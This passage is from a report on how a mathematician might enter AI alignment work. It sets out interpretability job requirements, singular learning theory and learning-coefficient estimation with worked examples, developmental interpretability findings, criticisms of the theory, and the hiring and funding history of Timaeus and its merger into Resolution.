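MATS said the ranking was true only at that time, and its interviewees gave no consistent forecast of what they would need later. But job advertisements from 2026 suggest that little has changed at the large companies. Anthropic still tells candidates to expect "messy experimental science" and treats research and engineering as a single job.

### One mathematician's application

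Suppose a mathematician has just finished a PhD on representations of finite groups. She has published three good papers and written a few short programs to check examples, but she has never trained a neural network. The job advertisements don't include pass rates, so any account of where she would fail is partly guesswork, but the requirements make some points of failure more likely than others.

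Her first difficulty is the application form. Anthropic would count her papers, since it accepts a research record in any field, but she has no interpretability work to show. Goodfire would probably accept her degree and then look for fluent Python. OpenAI would look for research engineering. If she applies now, she will probably hear nothing back and won't get to answer any questions about mathematics.

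Nanda advises beginners to spend no more than a month on the basics and then learn from small projects, expecting to abandon some of them. The entry requirement was modest in 2023, when Olah said that replicating a published result, for example, was enough experience to apply. But MATS estimated that people from outside the field could need six months or more to become useful Iterators. Candidates without a grant or a place on a funded training programme have to fund those months themselves, and some will give up for that reason alone. AI coding tools have probably shortened the preparation, though the companies still ask for Python.

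Her degree also helps most here. She can train a small network to combine the elements of a group, and she will recognise irreducible representations in its parameters, which most programmers would first have to read about. Such networks still need work. Nanda co-wrote the first of the three papers that gave conflicting accounts of them, and he told Wiblin that it had taken two follow-ups to correct the errors. He thought he believed the third paper, but wasn't entirely sure.

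An applicant who has finished a project may next face a timed programming test. MATS took the view that, of two people with the same score, the one who finishes sooner is the better Iterator. Publishing excellent papers doesn't build that speed. A physicist who spent her doctorate fitting models to telescope data would probably do better than a pure mathematician, because she has been writing analysis code for years. This may be one reason to expect physicists to move into interpretability more easily, although both groups know much the same linear algebra.

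Research interviews should suit her better, since she is used to defending an argument, but she may have to unlearn the habit of settling definitions first. A strong Iterator will predict how an experiment will turn out and say what she would run next whether or not she is right, often before anyone has properly defined the terms, as with "features" in superposition research. A mathematician who can't bear to work that way will find the interview uncomfortable, and if she responds by proposing her own theory of what a feature is, she'll look like an inexperienced Connector.

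Some applicants also have to do a work trial, which Anthropic said in 2024 could affect an employee's pay. In the trial, they would have to find their way around a large body of other people's code. MATS warned that many professional developers would struggle with the code at the biggest laboratories. Small projects on finite groups are poor preparation for this, since one person can write all the code for one and remember how it works.

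A mathematician or physicist may turn down an offer because of the job's location or the limited freedom to choose problems. Goodfire expects staff to work in its San Francisco office five days a week. Anthropic also based its post in San Francisco, though it would sometimes consider exceptional candidates for remote work. When Google DeepMind recruited for a new group that would apply interpretability to models already in use, it told applicants that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD. It said they would spend about half their time implementing existing methods, and that some of the engineering would be tedious. It added that the job probably wouldn't suit people with strong and unusual opinions about what to research. A mathematician drawn to alignment by the kind of problem MIRI used to work on might well conclude that the job wouldn't suit her.

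## Singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

Singular learning theory (SLT) might suit such a mathematician better, because its theorems came well before its experiments. Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed it in the 2000s as a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. He used algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations describe. Neural networks are models of this kind, and since about 2023 a small group of alignment researchers has used his theory to study how they learn. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland (2025) compares AI with the steam engine, which engineers could not make safe without a scientific theory. He works at Timaeus, a research organisation that has run many of the field's experiments.

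### Why parameter counts mislead

Classical statistics works well for regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and any small change to the parameters changes the predictions to first order. A straight line is a regular model because each slope and intercept gives a different line. As data accumulate, the plausible parameters concentrate in a bell-shaped distribution around a single best setting. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing models, relies on this. Its penalty is ½ log n for each parameter, where n is the number of examples and log is the natural logarithm.

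Any model that isn't regular is singular. One of the simplest is f(x) = w₁w₂x, where doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the function unchanged. If the right output is always zero, the best settings are all those with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0. These settings form a cross, which a bell-shaped distribution can't match.

Applying the classical penalty to a neural network gives absurd results. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters that learns to read handwritten digits from 50,000 images and does well on new ones. The criterion would give it a penalty of about 2.7 million, or 54 per image. Guessing blindly among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3 per image, so the criterion would rank guessing above the network, however accurate the network was.

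### Free energy and the learning coefficient

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a spread of belief over all parameter settings. After n examples it multiplies the prior at each setting w by exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on those examples. Adding up the results over a region of parameter space gives the region's total weight Z, and F = −log Z is its free energy, a term from physics. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability, meaning probability after seeing the data. Watanabe proved that, under certain technical conditions,

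F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + smaller terms,

where L is now the loss at the region's best setting, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the learning coefficient.

Roughly, settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n get almost no weight, so the total is about exp(−nL) times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. If V(ε), the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, shrinks in proportion to a power of ε, then λ is defined as that power. V(1/n) is then proportional to n^(−λ), and taking −log gives λ log n.

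Three small losses, each with a minimum of zero, show how this works:

- For L = w², the loss is at most ε when |w| ≤ ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.
- For L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The bottom of the valley is flatter, and more settings are nearly as good as the best one.
- For L = w₁²w₂², which is the loss of the two-parameter model above up to a constant, take the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The condition is |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε, and integration gives an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The power of ε is 1/2, so λ = 1/2, and the extra logarithm means that m = 2.

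The regular loss w₁² + w₂² is below ε on a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001 the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the region around the cross has an area of 0.22, about 700 times as large. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, which matches the classical penalty. Steepness doesn't affect λ, because 100w² gives a shorter interval than w² but the same exponent.

Algebraic geometry helps when λ is harder to find from the loss. If the loss is a product of powers u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂)… and the volume element carries factors u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂)…, then λ is the smallest of the fractions (hᵢ + 1)/(2kᵢ). Most losses don't have this form, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964 guarantees a change of coordinates that produces it. For w₁² + w₂², we can use w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²), where the second factor is never zero, and the change of coordinates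 stretches areas by a factor of |u|. Therefore k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = 1, which matches the disc calculation. Since h and k are whole numbers, λ is always rational.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted Watanabe's quantity to the neighbourhood of a single parameter setting, such as the one where training stops. This local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate the loss is there, and a lower value means an effectively simpler network. The paper also describes the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the tolerated error is halved.

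### A phase transition

Watanabe's formula sets accuracy against simplicity, and the balance shifts as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10, while solution B has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 20. Ignoring the smaller terms,

F(A) − F(B) = 0.001n − 10 log n.

With 50,000 examples this is about −58, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours A, the less accurate solution. It favours the two equally when n = 10,000 log n, at about 117,000 examples, and favours B beyond that.

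The change is abrupt because free energy is a logarithm. The odds go from about 440 to 1 for A at 110,000 examples to about 2,100 to 1 for B at 125,000, although only the amount of data has changed and not the solutions. Such a learner would keep a simple solution for a long time and then quickly switch to a more complicated one, perhaps several times. If neural networks learn in a similar way, a researcher could track the LLC through training to look for when new structure forms.

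### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the trained parameters w* at random and measure how much the loss rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average L(w) − L(w*)).

The average is over settings w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²). Here β, which physicists would call an inverse temperature, is 1/log n, and γ controls how strongly the samples are kept near w*.

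The formula gives the right answers in the simple cases. With L = w⁴ and no tether, the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4. With L = w², the estimate is 1/2. Physicists know this calculation as the equipartition theorem, and Lau and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies the learning coefficient with a heat capacity.

To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with deliberate noise. The sampler starts at w* and repeatedly changes w by

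(ε/2)[−nβ × gradient of the loss on a small batch + γ(w* − w)] + random noise of variance ε,

where ε is now the step size. It discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest. Each step costs about as much as a step of training.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but its parameters are highly redundant. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already derived the exact learning coefficient for these networks. Across more than 500 randomly built networks, ranging from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, the estimates were close to the true values, even when the starting point came from training.

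The method can still give wrong estimates. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large make the estimate too high or cause it to diverge. A strong tether masks the shape of the loss, while a weak one lets the sampler move to a better solution, which can even make the estimate negative. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also describes tuning the sampler's settings to keep it numerically stable.

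Even a perfect sampler can underestimate the learning coefficient. For w₁²w₂² on the square, with no penalty for distance from the starting point, the exact average gives an estimate of about 0.39 when nβ is 1,000 and 0.44 when it is a million. The true value is 0.5, but the estimate approaches it very slowly because of the logarithm in the volume.

Estimates of a transformer's learning coefficient can't be checked against a true value. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each exact value generally requires its own mathematical analysis, and gives an upper bound for one type of small network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for polynomials in two parameters. It also notes that nobody has proved that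 the SGLD sampler converges. Researchers therefore mostly compare estimates made under the same settings, and trust the ranking of the estimates more than their values.

Finding exact coefficients is a job for algebraic geometers, and alignment research has little other work for them. Estimating coefficients for real networks instead requires people who can run a sampler and tell when it has failed. A physicist who has done simulations may be better prepared for that than a geometer.

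Lau and colleagues made early use of the estimates to compare training methods. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (how much earlier steps carry over into later ones). In most runs the training loss fell to zero, so it couldn't be used to tell the networks apart, but the LLC was lower with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. The networks with lower LLCs were also more accurate on new images. This fits the idea that such methods favour simpler solutions, though it is only a correlation.

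### Stages of development

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms in a network during training, often by tracking the LLC. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC at many points in the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and did linear regression. Each prompt gave it examples of a new linear rule, and it had to predict the next value.

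They placed boundaries where the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in each network between the boundaries. Some changes involve attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. An induction head, for instance, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow again.

| Network | Training steps | What changed |
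|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicted from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Used position and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token began to form |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| Language | After 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
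| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights shrank to zero |
| Regression | After 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

Researchers who check enough measurements will probably find something changing in any stretch of training, so the matches could be partly luck. But earlier interpretability research had already identified induction heads as important, and the LLC curve, which was computed without any information about them, showed when they formed. Hoogland and colleagues also found similar boundaries when they repeated the training from other random starting points. In the regression network, standard measures of curvature did not show the boundaries clearly.

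Researchers can use the LLC without knowing what mechanism the network ends up learning, whereas the progress measures for modular addition require that knowledge. They can therefore notice a change first and then investigate it, though they can't tell from the LLC what has changed.

Estimating λ takes a lot of computation. The estimates for the language model took about 200 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, though a version with fewer samples took about two hours on Google's chips. Hoogland and colleagues also departed from the theory by replacing n/log n in the formula with m/log m, where m is the batch size. With batches of 100, this makes nβ about 22, so the sampled settings have an average excess loss of λ/22. The estimate therefore describes a fairly wide neighbourhood rather than the infinitesimal one in the definition.

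A learning coefficient for a whole network doesn't show how its parts differ. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of two-layer language model but measured the coefficient while varying only one attention head's parameters at a time, and tracked each head's value over training. When they grouped the resulting curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. Heads with simple functions, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low values. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more common token sequences ended with higher values.

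Wang and colleagues also measured the loss on different text. The model had two induction heads with nearly identical coefficients at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. They predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at where the model's predictions got worse the most. For the head with the higher coefficient, the affected passages contained more punctuation and special characters. This is better evidence than a matching curve, because they made a prediction from the measurement and then tested it with a separate experiment that could have contradicted it.

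### Spectroscopy, and other uses of the sampler

By 2025 researchers were using the same samples for more than the LLC. A physicist can work out how a magnet will respond to a weak field from the way it fluctuates when there is no field, and similar reasoning applies to a network. Suppose the training data contained slightly more cases of token y following text x. If their share rises by a small amount h, the loss changes from L to L + h(ℓ − L), where ℓ is the loss on that one prediction. Let φ be a measurement of some component, such as an attention head. Differentiating the average of φ over the samples shows that it changes by

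−nβh × covariance of φ and (ℓ − L).

The covariance, with its minus sign, is the component's susceptibility to that example. Researchers can compute it without retraining anything.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 pairs of context and next token in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. Each pair has a list of susceptibilities, one for each attention head. They compare the method to inferring a molecule's structure from the light it absorbs. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, the network should respond to them similarly, and their lists should be close together.

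A clustering algorithm found 510 groups. It separated asterisks used for multiplication from those marking italics, and put "will", "must", "should" and "would" in the same group. A language model labeled the groups, and people checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

About half the groups (50.8%) matched features that other researchers had found with sparse autoencoders. Agreement between methods that start from such different mathematics is encouraging. But the autoencoder features came from a different model, with 70 million parameters. The clustering also puts every token in exactly one group, whereas several features are usually active at once. Gordon and colleagues warn against giving the percentage too much weight. The unmatched groups could be structure that autoencoders miss or a result of the difference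 between the models.

The groups stayed together in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when Gordon and colleagues ran the clustering from scratch on larger models, they found only 241 to 358 groups, perhaps because sampling is harder in more dimensions. The method had scaled up quickly since an earlier susceptibility study in 2025, which used a model with 3 million parameters, but nobody had shown that it works on the largest commercial models.

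Data attribution aims to identify the training examples responsible for a behaviour. The classical method requires inverting the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which is impossible when the loss is completely flat in some direction. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse with another covariance, between the loss on a training example and the quantity the researcher wants to explain. The calculation uses the same sampler, so it has the same weaknesses.

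λ can also be understood in terms of compression. A sender can transmit a dataset by sending a model's parameters, followed by whatever the model fails to predict. The parameters need not be more precise than the data justify, and specifying them to a tolerance of 1/n takes a message of length about −log V(1/n), or λ log n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a precise version of this for singular models and relates the LLC to practical ways of compressing networks. Researchers could therefore check the LLC against evidence from outside the theory by measuring how far a network can be compressed before its performance suffers.

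All these experiments concern networks that learn to predict. Companies also train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replaced loss with regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy, and proved that an LLC plays the same role for regret as it does for loss. They then trained a network to move around a small grid. Its regret fell in sudden steps, and its LLC rose in steps at the same moments, as the theory predicts. A gridworld is much simpler than a commercial system, but extending the theory to reinforcement learning matters for alignment because goals and strategies are easier to study in a system that acts.

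### Does it explain why networks generalise?

Skalse thinks people have oversold SLT. He wants to know why a large network usually finds a function that works on new data, when countless others would fit the training data but fail on new data. Some accounts of SLT suggest that this happens because the posterior favours a low λ, a low λ means simplicity, and simple functions generalise. Skalse objects to the second step, because whether a low λ goes with simple functions depends on how parameters map to functions, which the general theory doesn't take into account.

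Lau and colleagues supply a neat example in reply to him. Take a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1,

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is very simple and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the squared error grows like (w − 1)², so f₁ has λ = 1/2. Near w = 0 it grows like w¹⁶, so f₂ has λ = 1/16. If the data can't tell the two functions apart, a Bayesian learner will favour the lookup table. Lau and colleagues accept that λ measures how hard a function is for a particular model to represent, and that it doesn't measure how simple the function is in itself. They suspect that the two coincide in neural networks, whose parameters act more like a program than like a dial between two ready-made answers, but they have no proof.

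Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of most of these experiments, discussed the criticism with Skalse in the comments under *my criticism of singular learning theory*. He wasn't sure that Skalse's example, a polynomial with 15 parameters, worked in detail, but agreed that some such example must exist. He thought SLT came close to explaining how any model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse replied that he couldn't have put his criticism better. Murfet also admitted having met people who believed that SLT had already explained why neural networks generalise on real data, and called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair.

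They still disagreed about what to study. Skalse favours studying the map from parameters to functions directly, since in neural networks far more parameter settings seem to produce simple functions than complicated ones. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* responded that this is also research on singular models and could count as part of SLT. Murfet and Skalse both expected SLT to be most useful for understanding phase transitions, so Skalse's criticism does little damage to developmental interpretability. But it weakens the case for SLT as a general theory of what networks will do in new situations, which is what alignment researchers most want.

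### Finite data and gradient descent

Watanabe's formula becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that with finite data and very many parameters, the errors could be enormous. The formula also depends on the loss being exactly degenerate. For example, if L = w⁴ + 0.0001w², the quadratic term dominates near zero, so the true λ is 1/2. But it dominates only when the loss is below roughly 10⁻⁸, so a learner with far fewer than a hundred million examples would behave as if λ were 1/4.

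The objection applies more strongly to the theorem than to the experiments. A sampler working at a finite temperature would give an estimate near 1/4 here, which is more useful to anyone with a finite dataset. But researchers can then no longer treat the estimate as Watanabe's λ, and have to justify it by what it predicts.

Engineers also don't train networks by Bayesian updating. The theory describes how a posterior moves as examples accumulate, whereas gradient descent follows one path from a random start and can get stuck. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls Bayesian learning the best understood way of learning for singular models, which explains why the theory uses it but doesn't show that the results carry over to gradient descent. Despite his other criticisms, Skalse isn't worried by this, because experiments suggest that gradient descent finds much the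 same functions as random sampling would. Another commenter on his post thought the difference mattered far more than most people realised, and cited networks that memorise modular addition even though a general solution exists.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2023 study of a toy model of superposition by Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and others. Under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, the model jumped between ways of storing the features, and the estimated LLC jumped too. Hoogland and colleagues cite this study but call their own use of the theory an analogy, and say nobody yet understands the general connection.

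### How common are phase transitions?

Sudden jumps may also be rare outside small networks. A large model learns many things at once, so its overall progress could look smooth even if it learned each one abruptly. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, and think that only big changes, such as learning to use examples in a prompt, will show up in the LLC of a whole network. Their method needs only brief pauses between periods of change, so the changes can be slow. Measuring one component at a time also helps, because a single head's development can be visible when the network's is not. Researchers can compute susceptibilities for a finished model, so these don't depend on transitions.

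The falls in the LLC are harder to explain. In the worked example, the posterior moves to a solution with a lower loss and a higher λ, but the language model's LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and the regression network's LLC fell through two long stages. A fall is compatible with Watanabe's formula, because a lower λ at the same loss also reduces the free energy. The regression network's LLC may have fallen partly because so many weights had shrunk to zero, which left other parameters with no effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues consider a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

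## Timaeus as an employer, and its merger into Resolution

Timaeus, whose researchers ran many of the experiments on learning coefficients, began in October 2023 with a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. In its launch announcement, Timaeus wrote that it could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million by mid-2024 if the research went well. It also meant to train researchers, and planned to pilot a course at the University of Melbourne modelled on the mathematical methods courses that physicists take.

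Jesse Hoogland, Timaeus's co-founder and executive director, has a background in physics, according to his MATS mentor profile, *Jesse Hoogland*. According to an earlier MATS profile, he was a trainee there in the winter of 2022–23, in a group on deceptive AI led by Evan Hubinger. Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and helped to organise the conferences from which developmental interpretability emerged. Hubinger was later one of the four people who led the Manifund grant, and one of Timaeus's two advisers. Timaeus was new and had few results to show, so it needed backers who already knew its people, such as Hubinger.

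Daniel Murfet brought mathematical expertise to Timaeus. In MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, he lists his fields at the University of Melbourne as algebraic geometry, mathematical logic, some mathematical physics and, most recently, statistical learning theory. He kept his academic post for Timaeus's first year or so, then gave up tenure in early 2025 to direct its research full time. By then Timaeus had grown beyond a start-up on a single small grant, but it was still small. In a review of its progress, Timaeus (2025) reported that it had grown from four people to eight, would soon have up to 12, and had about $2.5 million for 2025.

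By the spring of 2026 Timaeus had about 20 people, mostly in Berkeley, Melbourne and London.

### What the advertisements asked for

Timaeus first hired research assistants, several around its launch, and advertised for two in 2024. Its next three hiring rounds were for more qualified people.

| Round | Posts | Pay | Degree for scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | One research lead, two scientists, one engineer | $70,000–140,000 a year | Bachelor's |
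| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers, no numbers given | $50–100 an hour | Graduate degree or equivalent |
| Spring 2026 | Three scientists, one engineer | $80,000–200,000 a year | Graduate degree or equivalent experience |

In the first of these rounds, Timaeus wanted scientists with a strong mathematical background, but their main duty was to run experiments on networks. None of the four posts mainly involved proving theorems.

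The spring 2026 round included such a post. Timaeus (2026) described three kinds of scientist: an experimentalist, a theorist, and a computational statistician who would improve the samplers it uses for its measurements. The theorist had to be comfortable proving theorems, and Timaeus preferred someone with a PhD in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science. Programming was only a bonus, so a pure mathematician who had never trained a network had a much better chance there than at Anthropic, OpenAI or Goodfire. Timaeus already employed people with backgrounds in algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics, information theory and statistical physics.

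The two hiring rounds with stated numbers offered eight posts in total, assuming Timaeus meant to hire one scientist of each kind. One post was for a theorist, two were for engineers, one was for a research lead, and four were for scientists who would mainly run experiments or work on sampling. Most of the posts were therefore for computational work, although Timaeus was founded on a mathematical theory. This breakdown is rough, because Timaeus expected many of its best candidates to fall between the descriptions.

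The reason is probably that the measurements were hard to scale up. By early 2025, Timaeus could estimate the LLC of models with billions of parameters, and it wanted to reach tens of billions. That takes people who can fit a sampler into the memory of many chips and choose its settings without trying every combination.

Timaeus did not require deep knowledge of SLT in any of the three rounds. It could hardly have done so, since few people outside its circle of collaborators had studied the theory. Without that requirement, the posts were more accessible to mathematicians and physicists, who could learn the theory on the job, but also to machine-learning engineers.

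The January 2026 positions were the least secure. Timaeus tied them to grants lasting six months to a year, and said it couldn't commit to anything longer until it had further funding. It derived the hourly rate from a salary range of $80,000 to $160,000, plus about 30% to make up for the lack of benefits. At $50 an hour, 52 forty-hour weeks come to $104,000, which is $80,000 plus 30%. But a contractor who took the five weeks' holiday that Timaeus gave its employees would earn $94,000, and have to pay for health insurance out of that.

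The higher maximum in the spring included a 25% bonus for working at one of the three hubs. Without the bonus, the top salary was still $160,000. Even with it, the top salary at Timaeus only matched the bottom of Goodfire's range and was far below Anthropic's minimum. Timaeus also offered flexible hours and only two or three hours of meetings a week, and it was starting a fellowship for tenured academics who wanted to contribute without giving up their positions as Murfet had.

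### Melbourne and other employers

Timaeus did much of its early research with people at the University of Melbourne, where Murfet supervised students on SLT before Timaeus existed. One of them, Liam Carroll, finished a master's degree in mathematics there in 2021 with a thesis on phase transitions in neural networks. He now uses SLT to build tools for AI safety assurance at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and Timaeus helps fund his post.

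Carroll's career is only weak evidence of where Murfet's other students went. Someone could easily count the same demand twice, because Carroll's job is at a second institution but Timaeus partly funds it. The University of Melbourne lost a professor when Murfet left, but the city kept some of the work as one of Timaeus's hubs.

Outside Timaeus, SLT tended to be one interest among several. The Topos Institute's *Call for 2025 Summer Research Associates* lists Shaowei Lin, who has a mathematics PhD from Berkeley, as a former director of research. His work there drew on singular learning, information theory, type theory and category theory. A mathematician who wanted a paid job working mainly on SLT and alignment therefore had few places to apply apart from Timaeus.

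Some people came to SLT from more theoretical kinds of alignment research. Baker, for example, trained at MATS in 2022 under John Wentworth, whose questions are close to those of agent foundations. He then did independent research for more than a year before returning to MATS in January 2024 to work with Murfet and Hoogland. Both MATS periods were training placements, so his case is better evidence that researchers are interested in SLT than that the field offers them jobs.

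### From Sequent to Resolution

In June 2026 Timaeus and researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, formed a new nonprofit. AISI had been one of Timaeus's funders, and in early 2025 the two were jointly studying whether SLT could distinguish a model that has memorised the answers to a test from one that can solve the problems, and how far a thief could compress a stolen model.

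They called the new organisation Sequent, then found that a start-up in formal verification had taken the name about a month earlier. They changed it to Resolution two weeks after the launch. The organisation gave two reasons for the choice. Resolution is a basic method in logic for generating proofs automatically, and resolution of singularities is the change of coordinates from algebraic geometry that Watanabe's theory uses to calculate λ.

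Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, including Murfet and Hoogland. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist and earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, leads the research. The directors of the research areas report to him but have a good deal of freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire.

The scientific case for merging is that each group's work might fill a gap in the other's. The AISI team studied scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, but training might never reach that equilibrium. SLT is about which solutions a learner reaches, so it could help here. SLT might also reveal when in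 training an intervention would have the most effect, but it can't determine which behaviour to encourage. Resolution hopes that scalable oversight will do that.

This is a sensible reason for the two groups to talk to each other, but it doesn't require a merger. Resolution also had practical reasons. AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outsiders who lack good security, and good security is expensive for a team of 20. One organisation can raise a very large sum more easily than several can. The founders also worried about speed, because if separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will manage only about six rounds.

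They could have got the models and the security by joining an AI company, but chose not to, partly because they might find that alignment is harder than people hope and want to say so loudly. They also thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

At the launch, Resolution aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. A July listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, *Operations Staff*, gave a faster schedule of more than 60 staff in six months, though the board used AI to write the summary. In August, a notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* put the staff at nearly 30. Timaeus alone had employed about 20 in the spring, and some of the others came from AISI. So in its first couple of months Resolution had mostly gathered existing jobs under one employer, and counting all its staff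 as new demand would overstate the increase several times over.

### A $160 million grant

Resolution's money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which was also MIRI's largest funder in 2020. The grant has a base of $108 million, part of which Resolution will pass on to other researchers. Up to $52 million more depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs, for a maximum of $160 million. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

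Even the base is about 760 times the grant that launched Timaeus, and 14 times MIRI's highest annual spending between 2019 and 2023. This money has changed what a theorist can earn. Resolution's September 2026 advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* listed salaries from $236,000 to $930,000, depending on level. Resolution expected a strong scientist who could run a well-defined project to start at $236,000 or $346,000. Even the lowest of these salaries is above the highest that Timaeus had offered a few months earlier. The in-person salaries in the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing are identical, so mathematicians at Resolution are probably on the same scale. Resolution admits that it can't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff, but the cash is now comparable.

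Paying sixty people $346,000 each would cost about $21 million a year, so the base could cover their salaries for five years if it paid for nothing else. But it will also have to pay for a lot of computing, since the founders expect most of their impact to come from automated research.

The posts are better funded than Timaeus's hourly contracts, but they depend on one organisation's opinion of the work, because Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution hopes to raise more from a mix of sources once it has shown some success. The conditional $52 million also gives its leaders a reason to hire quickly, which may be good for applicants in 2026 but less good for employees if the next funding round falls short.

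### The agent foundations team

By early September 2026 Resolution had hired Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni as an agent foundations team, which Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. Demski had been looking for funding in 2024, and Garrabrant led the work on logical induction. The five intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's team, with projects on what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory.

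At least two former members of MIRI's team again have jobs doing the kind of research they did there, rather than interpretability jobs that happen to suit them. But the new team has only five people, and it formed more than two years after the departures from MIRI.

Gillen isn't much more optimistic about this research than MIRI's leaders were when they stopped funding it. He thinks that, like most AI safety work, it is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race to build superintelligence. He wants to continue anyway because he thinks the knowledge will be needed at some point and finds the questions interesting. The team's survival therefore depends on Resolution's leaders and funder continuing to support work with a low chance of success, and they may stop if they come to expect superintelligence within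 a year or two.

The team also has reservations about its new employer. Gillen had worried that efforts to automate alignment research might speed up AI development in general. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid this, but he made clear that by joining he was not endorsing everything else it does.

### Experienced people and automated research

Resolution doesn't currently plan to recruit early-career researchers who need substantial mentorship. In 2023, by contrast, Timaeus complained that AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors, and set out to train people. Timaeus had already been raising its hiring requirements. It began with research assistants, accepted scientists with a bachelor's degree in 2025, and wanted a graduate degree in 2026.

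The policy probably matters less to someone with a PhD than it appears to, because "experienced" seems to mean experienced in research, not necessarily in alignment. Applicants for the philosophy posts, which were open to mathematicians, could explain why they wanted to change field if they had no record in alignment. A mathematician with a doctorate and a few good papers could plausibly qualify if she can run a project without much supervision. It would be much harder for a final-year undergraduate, or for a self-taught researcher like some who came to alignment through MIRI's writing.

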